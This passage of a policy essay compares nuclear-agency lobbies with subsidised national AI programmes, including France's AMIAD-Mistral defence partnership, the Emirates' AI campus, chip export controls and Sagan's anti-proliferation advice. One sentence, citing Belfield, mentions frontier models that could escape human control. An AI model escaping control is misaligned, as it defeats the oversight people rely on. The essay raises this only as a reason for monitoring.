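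Miller offers another explanation, that foreign governments watch power programmes closely because they are large and valuable, and can threaten something the owner badly needs. Losing a training course or an IAEA project does much less harm. This would explain why weapons are linked to nuclear aid but not to power stations. Another possible explanation is that the most ambitious agencies may have been research organisations with little electricity to sell. The existing data cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

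Fuhrmann's measure relates more directly to the agencies, since many agreements trained their staff or equipped their laboratories. He gives the creation of a "nuclear-related bureaucracy" as one reason why aid makes governments more willing to seek weapons. But he measured the aid and the weapons programmes, not the bureaucracy that was supposed to connect them. His result would look the same if trained staff made a bomb cheaper, or if a government became more interested in weapons because it had new skills, without any official pressing for their use. He cites South African policymakers who traced their programme to a "technological can-do mentality", which fits an explanation based on technological momentum at least as well as one based on a campaign for a bigger budget.

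Researchers also count the start of weapons programmes, while agencies often wanted something short of that. Bhabha's main aim was probably a weapons option, and an agency with that aim could succeed by winning money for a reprocessing plant, even if no weapons programme followed. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries built enrichment or reprocessing plants without acquiring nuclear weapons, 15 of them with power programmes. Some of those plants had commercial purposes, but others may have been what a cautious lobby had asked for.

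The statistical studies also fail to capture Sarabhai's halt to India's explosives work in 1966, which is some of the best evidence that an agency's director can matter. Singh and Way treat India as pursuing weapons continuously from 1964 to 1988. Jo and Gartzke record a break from 1965 to 1972, although scientists at Trombay had resumed work by late 1967. In any case, Fuhrmann and Miller both drop a country from their analyses of why weapons programmes start once it begins to pursue weapons, so nothing that happened inside India's programme after 1964 can affect their results.

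### Data for a direct test

A direct test would begin with every state that had an atomic agency, whether or not it ever built a power station. Researchers would follow each agency from its foundation, including those that lobbied and lost and those that never lobbied. For every year they would need to record:

- the agency's budget, staff and legal powers, and whether it reported to a minister or directly to the head of government
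- who ran it, and what that person had said about weapons before taking the job
- what the agency asked for, with dates, separating a reactor, a reprocessing plant, work on explosives and a bomb
- what the armed forces, the finance ministry and the foreign ministry advised
- what the government approved, refused or stopped

Studying smaller decisions would help with the shortage of cases, because governments have started weapons programmes only a few times but have decided on budgets, reactors and reprocessing plants hundreds of times. Researchers could compare countries with similar threats and industries to see whether independent agencies won more of these decisions than closely supervised ones did. They should not compare only agencies of equal size, because an agency may gain influence partly by growing. The people who classify the agencies' requests should not know which countries later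 built a bomb, since it is easy to see a weapons lobby in any request from a country that did.

Sudden changes in an agency's leadership would be particularly useful to study. A director's unexpected death is unrelated to foreign threats, so a policy change soon afterwards is better evidence of the director's influence than one that follows a planned replacement. Raoul Dautry, Bhabha and Sarabhai all died in office. But Shastri died less than two weeks before Bhabha, so India changed its prime minister and its atomic chairman in the same month, and researchers would need many such cases to separate the effects of the two changes.

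A dataset built from open archives would contain too many lobbies that failed. Australia, which gave up its attempt to acquire nuclear weapons, has published many of its documents. South Africa burned the papers recording its nuclear decisions, and Pakistan keeps its files closed. In India, Bhabha and Nehru settled much of their business in private meetings.

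## Could subsidised AI programmes create similar constituencies?

National artificial intelligence (AI) programmes, unlike the early atomic ones, are recent enough for researchers to record what people ask for before anyone knows the outcome. A subsidised programme is one that receives money or equipment from its own government, a foreign government or an international scheme. Governments justify such programmes on the familiar grounds of economic growth, prestige and less dependence on foreign suppliers.

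Subsidised AI programmes could create constituencies like those around the atomic agencies, and France already has many of the elements of one. But the French company at the centre of the programme has publicly asked mostly for contracts, staff and lighter regulation, which is very different from pressing the state to acquire something dangerous.

### What would correspond to the bomb

An atomic lobby got its way when a government built a nuclear explosive or paid for the means to build one. AI has no single product of that kind, and a tax office that buys a chatbot has taken no step towards a weapon. Three government decisions come closer:

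- to train the country's own frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model among the most capable in the world
- to give AI a direct part in fighting, for example by letting it command robots or choose targets
- to refuse an international agreement that would limit either of these

Training a frontier AI model, like running a bomb programme, is very expensive. Engineers feed the model vast amounts of data and adjust billions of internal numbers, its weights, until it performs well. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, needed about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2 four years earlier. He thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030. The data centre for it would draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, and would cost hundreds of billions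 of dollars. He wants governments to monitor such training because the resulting models could help people make cyberweapons or biological weapons, or could escape human control.

Military AI includes software for payrolls and spare parts, and only the part that directs force is comparable to a weapon. No treaty yet restricts the training of frontier AI models, so a lobby against restrictions would probably appear first in arguments over national or European law.

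A state could also want the AI equivalent of a weapons option, meaning enough chips, electricity and trained staff to build a frontier model within a known time. A national data centre provides part of that option while also running software for hospitals and universities, much as India's reprocessing plant could serve both breeder reactors and bombs. A request for a data centre is therefore weak evidence of what its sponsors ultimately want.

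### Lessons people have drawn from nuclear history

Mukherjee wrote his study of Homi Bhabha partly as a lesson about AI. He argues that a technical expert could gain similar influence over a national AI programme through scientific reputation, political skill and the support of a leader who can override normal procedures. Politicians might hesitate to challenge a famous researcher, as Shastri hesitated to criticise Bhabha by name. Mukherjee expects experts to gain such influence more easily in China or Russia, where fewer people share power, than in the United States.

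He thinks foreign friendships would matter less in AI than they did for Bhabha, who could arrange uranium supplies through an old colleague. Much AI research is public, and an expert could hardly use such a friendship to undo a legislature's restrictions on chips.

Mukherjee supports his list by comparing Bhabha with Indian scientists who lacked one advantage or another, such as Saha, who disagreed with Nehru about how to organise the work. The method is sensible, but all the cases come from one country and one period. The list also explains how an expert gets heard but not what the expert will ask for. Vikram Sarabhai, for example, had the same office and powers as Bhabha but used them to stop the explosives project.

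*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and groups them by subject into the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. None of these categories is about the pressure a national programme's own staff might put on their government, which is the subject of Sagan's domestic politics model.

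Hatz finds that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. The comparison gives researchers terms for describing rivalry between states, shows them which methods failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Comparing the lobbies requires even less technical similarity, because laboratory directors can want larger budgets whether they make plutonium or software, although the harm their success could do depends on the product.

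AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) sets out critics' three main objections to the analogy. AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb. Nuclear weapons require plutonium or enriched uranium, but AI has no input that suppliers can withhold so effectively. Even one old bomb transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

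These are strong objections to copying the IAEA or the NPT, but they do much less to rule out a domestic lobby. If anything, when a technology gains value gradually, its advocates have a reason to ask for a little more every year, and opponents have no obvious point at which to resist.

The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich also questions whether nuclear technology had the clear dividing line that critics say AI lacks. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement about where that line was, and that states had to negotiate it. The people who know enough about AI to help draw such a line will often work for the national programmes it would restrict. Bhabha was in that position when he negotiated the IAEA's rules on plutonium on India's behalf.

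### Giving access or building laboratories

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is the proposal closest to Atoms for Peace. The United States and its allies would lead an agreement whose members commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keeping advanced chips and cloud computing from states that did not join. The shared benefits would compensate members for accepting the restrictions.

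O'Keefe lists several forms of help, from subsidised use of existing models to cash. They would leave very different organisations behind:

| Form of help | What the recipient keeps if the help ends | Who would want it to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised access to models | Very little, because the provider can end the service | Hospitals, companies and ministries that use them |
| Adapting models to local needs | Local data and skills, and perhaps a copy of the model | A small technical team and its users |
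| Reserved computing power for running models | The chips, if they are inside the country | The data centre's operator and its customers |
| Domestic laboratories and training | Staff, buildings and possibly chips | A director, researchers and their ministry |
| Cash | Whatever the government bought | Whoever received the money |

People who only use a foreign model have little reason to press for a national one, unless they fear losing access. They may oppose a government project that could provoke the provider, much as officials in Taiwan worried that a weapons project could endanger their supply of nuclear fuel. A domestic laboratory is more likely to become a lobby, because it has a payroll to protect and a director who advises ministers. Computing power falls between the two. Operators can often use the same chips to run a model or to train one, so a centre that a donor funded to run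 models as a public service might later train them.

O'Keefe warns that under a badly designed scheme, a state could leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received. It would also keep the organisation that had learned to use them. Atoms for Peace had this effect in some countries, and a summary of blog posts that Hatz co-wrote lists faster nuclear proliferation among the programme's unintended results.

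The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, recommended that the United States help other countries get access to useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for frontier computing of their own (CNAS 2025). This would create fewer laboratories, but a government that wants independence may see it as an offer to remain a customer. O'Keefe expects China to offer technology with fewer conditions, so donors who refuse to support any local capacity may lose the chance to influence how a country builds it.

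### The French coalition

The French armed forces ministry has its own AI agency, AMIAD, and gets models from Mistral AI, a private company founded in Paris in 2023. The state funds the agency and its computers. Mistral depends on investors and customers, though Bpifrance, the state investment bank, has also invested in it.

The relationship has grown quickly. In October 2024 the Ministère des Armées reported in *la plus importante capacité de calcul classifiée dédiée à l’intelligence artificielle d’Europe* (2024) that it was acquiring Europe's largest classified computing system for AI, and that AMIAD was about to hire its hundredth engineer ahead of schedule. In March 2025 the ministry announced €15 million for a defence institute at the École polytechnique, an engineering school near Paris, and a programme to develop autonomous robots that move as a group. AMIAD also signed a preliminary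 agreement with Mistral.

A three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December 2025 (date from Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*). It lets the armed forces and several public bodies use Mistral's models, software and services, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). One of these bodies is the atomic energy commission (CEA), whose reactors made the plutonium for the first French bomb.

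In June 2026 the French armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an essential security interest. The Ministère des Armées' *La France désigne l’intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026) links the decision to the need to be ready for a possible major conflict by 2030. EU treaties use similar wording in an exception that lets governments exempt some arms contracts from normal market rules, so the declaration may make it easier to favour a French supplier.

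This programme has some of the features that helped atomic agencies become lobbies, but not all of them.

AMIAD has less autonomy than the early CEA had, because it belongs to a ministry, whereas the CEA answered to none. Mistral is freer, since its managers choose their own strategy and can campaign in public without a minister's permission. But it can spend public money only if it receives a grant or a contract.

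AMIAD oversees the framework agreement with Mistral AI and also does joint research with the company. Mistral's *Advancing defense research with cutting-edge AI technology* (2026) lists robotics and embedded systems among the subjects. The officials who should tell the minister whether Mistral's models are good enough are therefore also the company's research partners. Classified computing also makes outside checks harder. Even so, the minister has more sources of advice than Shastri had, because rival companies and university researchers can test the models that Mistral sells or publishes.

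India's scientists developed a "peaceful" explosive before their government had decided to build a bomb. A general contract for AI could similarly let military work advance ahead of a political decision, without the work being presented as peaceful. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026) describes a partnership that extends from drafting arms contracts to planning naval missions and helping to run Pendragon, a robotic unit. Officials could move in small steps from drafting contracts towards running robotic units, and ministers might never have to make one clear decision about how much of the fighting to entrust to AI.

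Mistral's potential allies include large defence companies. Airbus signed an agreement with it on aeronautics in May 2026 and later extended the cooperation to cybersecurity, according to La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026). Thales and Safran are involved with Mistral in Arcadia, a military command system. The state's arms procurement agency is rewriting its contract terms so that military equipment can incorporate AI from start-ups and AMIAD, as La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports. This would widen Mistral's market, but established arms makers could lose some control over their own products, which may make them unreliable allies.

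The coalition does not always get what it wants. Arcadia failed to win European Union funding, which La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) attributes to a view that the project was too French. The refusal concerned the distribution of industrial benefits and does not show that European officials were sceptical of military AI.

FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) notes that President Emmanuel Macron has made Mistral a symbol of French innovation. The constitution bars him from a third consecutive term in 2027, so his departure will test whether the programme can keep its support without him. If support falls sharply, it probably depended on his patronage, as Australia's Jervis Bay reactor depended on Gorton's. If it continues under a president who had shown little interest in Mistral, the ministry, the company and their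 industrial partners may have enough influence of their own to sustain it.

The timing does not suggest that this coalition invented a threat to justify its work. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, before Mistral existed, and the French army had good reasons to study drones and faster command systems whatever the company wanted. It is unclear whether the ministry or Mistral first proposed their partnership. The security model could explain most of this history, while commercial interests may have affected which supplier France chose and how much it bought.

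### What Mistral has asked for

Mistral's public requests are easier to establish than its private advice. In April 2026 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, urged European governments to buy more technology from European companies, arguing that this would pay for research and strengthen Europe's independence, including in defence (Bertuzzi, *Public procurement critical for the ‘survival’ of European tech, Mistral CEO says*, 2026). The company's policy proposals, *European AI*, also include a fast-track visa for AI specialists and their families, and incentives to keep talented people in Europe.

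Mistral is asking for customers and staff, and many software companies without military contracts would support these requests. Others share its concern about dependence, which could be sound even though it serves Mistral's interests. In *European Public AI*, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) argue that a few private companies from outside Europe control the technology, from computing power to finished applications. They support public AI, so they have no obvious interest in Mistral's sales.

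Mistral has also lobbied against regulation. In July 2025 it joined Airbus, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and others in asking the European Union to suspend the AI Act, its main law on AI, for two years. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules* (2025) reports that more than 45 organisations made the request, which covered rules on the most powerful models. The companies complained that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's competitiveness. The European Commission was unwilling to grant a general delay at that stage, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*.

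In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement to delay key obligations under the Act, and Parliament approved it in June, as Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) explains. The letter may have contributed, but the agreement came ten months later, after many other companies and governments had taken part in the argument.

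The letter is the closest Mistral has publicly come to opposing a limit on frontier models. It still falls well short of what the nuclear lobbies sought, because the signatories asked only for a delay, and the Act is not an arms control agreement and exempts systems built solely for military use. In these requests, Mistral does not ask France to build an autonomous weapon or reject a treaty.

However, lobbying for money is harder to distinguish from lobbying for capability when an AI company does it than when an atomic agency does. If an atomic agency received more money for power stations, it could not make a bomb from the electricity they produced. Mistral trains models, so it can spend the profits from an ordinary contract on training a larger model. Researchers should therefore examine how a company plans to use public money as well as what it says when requesting it. The amounts currently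 involved also matter. The €15 million for the French defence institute is less than a ten-thousandth of the investment Belfield associates with a frontier data centre in 2030, though the institute has a different purpose.

### The Emirates and the supply of chips

In the United Arab Emirates the government is the main sponsor. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, began releasing its Falcon models in 2023. The state also owns the country's main arms group, EDGE. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, as much as Belfield's training run for 2030 would need. Such a campus would normally serve many customers, so its size does not show that the Emirates intend to train a frontier model there.

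The Emirates have a patron and plenty of money, but it is hard to tell whether they have a lobby. A laboratory director who wanted a frontier model would need to persuade a few rulers in private, so there might be no public campaign to study. The initiative could also come from the rulers, as it mostly came from Bhutto in Pakistan, so an ambitious programme is not by itself evidence that scientists campaigned for it.

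American influence is easier to see. CNAS recommended that Washington continue to help the Emirates and Saudi Arabia build secure data centres, with safeguards to stop them overtaking the United States in computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), also an American research institute, proposed sorting countries into tiers for chip exports and using chips as leverage with states that both America and China hope to attract. It favoured better terms for India than the Biden administration had planned. The three governments therefore have to consider how Washington would react to a project that worried it, much as Sweden and South Korea did when they depended on American nuclear technology.

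Control over AI chips may give more leverage than control over nuclear goods did. Belfield found that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide made each item that nuclear suppliers control, while only one to three companies carried out many of the steps in making AI chips. A state that loses access to the best chips cannot easily find another source.

Cutting off chip deliveries would differ from cutting off reactor fuel. A reactor needs new fuel, whereas installed chips keep working, although they wear out and fall behind newer ones. A state can also copy model weights easily. Dependence on a chip supplier therefore restrains a programme most when its leaders want to stay at the frontier and expect to need several more generations of chips.

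It restrains military AI much less. AI Frontiers points out that freely available models may be good enough for intelligence work, logistics and some autonomous systems, so states would have less need for restricted chips. The commentary also predicts that smuggling, more efficient software and competition from Chinese manufacturers will weaken export controls over time. A defence agency could therefore get much of what it wanted while its civil colleagues worried about losing their suppliers.

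Export controls could even help advocates of a national programme, who can argue that a country dependent on foreign chips needs its own. France's lack of a supplier of enriched uranium similarly strengthened the case for natural-uranium reactors, which also made plutonium. The Carnegie Endowment warned that excessive controls would shut American companies out of foreign markets, while very loose ones would allow more smuggling to China, and no level of control removes both risks.

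### Private firms and civil demand

Private companies make AI lobbying more visible and harder to contain. They publish proposals and compete with one another, so a minister who doubts one company's estimates can ask a rival, whereas Bhabha had no competitor. But a company can threaten to move abroad, which a state agency cannot do. O'Keefe worries that governments will be lenient towards a "national champion", a company they favour for security or prestige. A state that relies on one company for its defence systems would find it awkward to enforce strict rules against that company.

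AI's many civil uses should make military work less attractive, because a company with plenty of civilian customers does not need military contracts to stay in business. Miller and Sagan made a similar argument about nuclear power.

A national laboratory that falls far behind foreign competitors would therefore deserve close attention. Its models might sell poorly on the open market, but defence ministries would still have reasons to prefer a domestic supplier. Mensch has warned that public contracts could become critical to the survival of European technology. He was asking for contracts in general, and his warning does not mean that Mistral is failing or wants to become an arms company, but it does show how a company might come to depend on the state. A rising share of revenue from defence could be an early sign of that dependence.

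AI's lack of a clear threshold is probably the most important difference from the nuclear cases. A series of modest upgrades can turn a planning tool into one that recommends targets, whereas gradually improving a power station cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Advocates therefore have less need to deceive, since they can describe every step accurately. A lobby's influence is also hard to measure, because there may be no single decision that it caused.

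One possible answer is to agree on thresholds in advance. The posts that Hatz co-wrote suggest "if-then commitments", under which developers may continue until tests find a specified dangerous ability, and must then take agreed precautions. Such a commitment would create an identifiable point of decision in a process of gradual improvement. Its value would depend on who ran the tests, because a laboratory that tested its own models would control the information meant to restrain it.

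### Adapting Sagan's advice

Sagan cautioned American officials to expect only modest influence over other countries' weapons lobbies, because the main causes lie within those countries, but he suggested several ways to strengthen the lobbies' opponents. Most of these could be adapted to AI, and they would be easier to introduce before a programme has powerful supporters.

Sagan wanted outsiders to give domestic critics accurate figures for the economic and environmental costs of nuclear weapons and the risk of accidents. An AI programme could easily repeat Bhabha's mistake by quoting the price of one training run and leaving out the data centre. Belfield expected the largest runs eventually to cost tens of billions of dollars, and the investment behind them to reach hundreds of billions. A finance ministry should see both figures, along with the costs of electricity, staff, failed experiments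 and replacement chips. These estimates should come from someone who has no prospect of running the project.

The main use of an accurate cost estimate is to prevent ministers from starting a project because it looks cheap, then continuing because they have already spent so much. It will not stop a government that is willing to pay.

Sagan reported a proposal to subtract the estimated budget of any suspect nuclear programme from a country's international loans, so that the rest of the government would notice what the programme cost them. A donor could similarly reduce its AI assistance by the amount a recipient spent on a project outside the agreed limits. The donor would need a reasonable estimate of secret spending, and the reduction would have little effect on rich countries such as France or the Emirates.

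Conditions on chips would reach more AI programmes. Belfield proposes allowing only states with a certified system of AI regulation to import the most advanced chips. A supplier could also deliver chips in stages, after inspectors had confirmed how the recipient was using earlier shipments. That would protect against O'Keefe's problem of a state leaving with everything at once. But the supplier would need to apply the rules consistently. If it waived them whenever it needed a diplomatic favour, a laboratory could reasonably advise its government to ignore them.

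Sagan saw the NPT as a source of domestic opposition to the bomb as well as a promise between states. Its negotiations and conferences gave officials in foreign and defence ministries a professional interest in keeping the treaty, and the IAEA made it harder for a country's own nuclear organisations to act without supervision. An AI agreement with regular inspections could give officials a similar interest in keeping it.

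National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could provide some of this expertise. They would need the access and security clearance to test military systems, and should not rely on funding from the agency whose work they examine. Hatz describes proposals in which private auditors check a company's management and security while public bodies remain responsible for the most safety-critical tests. In France, this would mean that someone other than AMIAD judges the systems AMIAD develops with Mistral.

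Inspectors and auditors can also become a lobby, since they depend on funding and might exaggerate a danger to keep their jobs. Publishing as much of their evidence as security allows would help outsiders notice any exaggeration.

Sagan recommended supporting research in other fields for scientists who might be attracted to weapons work, citing the cooperation between American and Russian laboratories in the 1990s. India's space programme gave Sarabhai a similar alternative to weapons work. Donors could offer AI researchers computing time for research on medicine, farming or how models fail, which they could publish and which colleagues abroad would value.

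Offering scientists prestige through civil research may work less well for AI than for physics. Ivan Supek's theoretical physics in Zagreb was of little use to a bomb project, but someone who learns to train a large medical model has skills that a military laboratory can use. Prestige might change what scientists want to work on, but they would still have those skills, so it is worth offering in addition to inspection rather than instead of it.

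Sagan also noted that people arguing against the bomb have a weaker case at home when nuclear powers keep testing and relying on their own weapons. Likewise, ministers in Paris, Abu Dhabi or New Delhi will find it hard to reject a national frontier AI project if the United States and China are rapidly developing their own while advising everyone else to hold back.

Sagan recognised that in nuclear policy a measure that addresses one motive may strengthen another, and the same tension exists with AI. Denying chips to a country may delay its AI programme, but it can also add to the country's fear of dependence and make the programme a matter of national pride. Promising reliable access to foreign models would ease that fear, but only if the supplier was likely to keep the promise during a political dispute.

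Donors who build local laboratories could require the recipient's cabinet to approve each major increase in computing power separately, after advice from its finance and foreign ministries, rather than giving the laboratories a large budget and complete freedom at the start. Australia's atomic agency worked under a similar rule. Separate approvals would also slow useful civil projects, so governments should reserve them for expansions large enough to make frontier training feasible and use ordinary budget rules for the rest.
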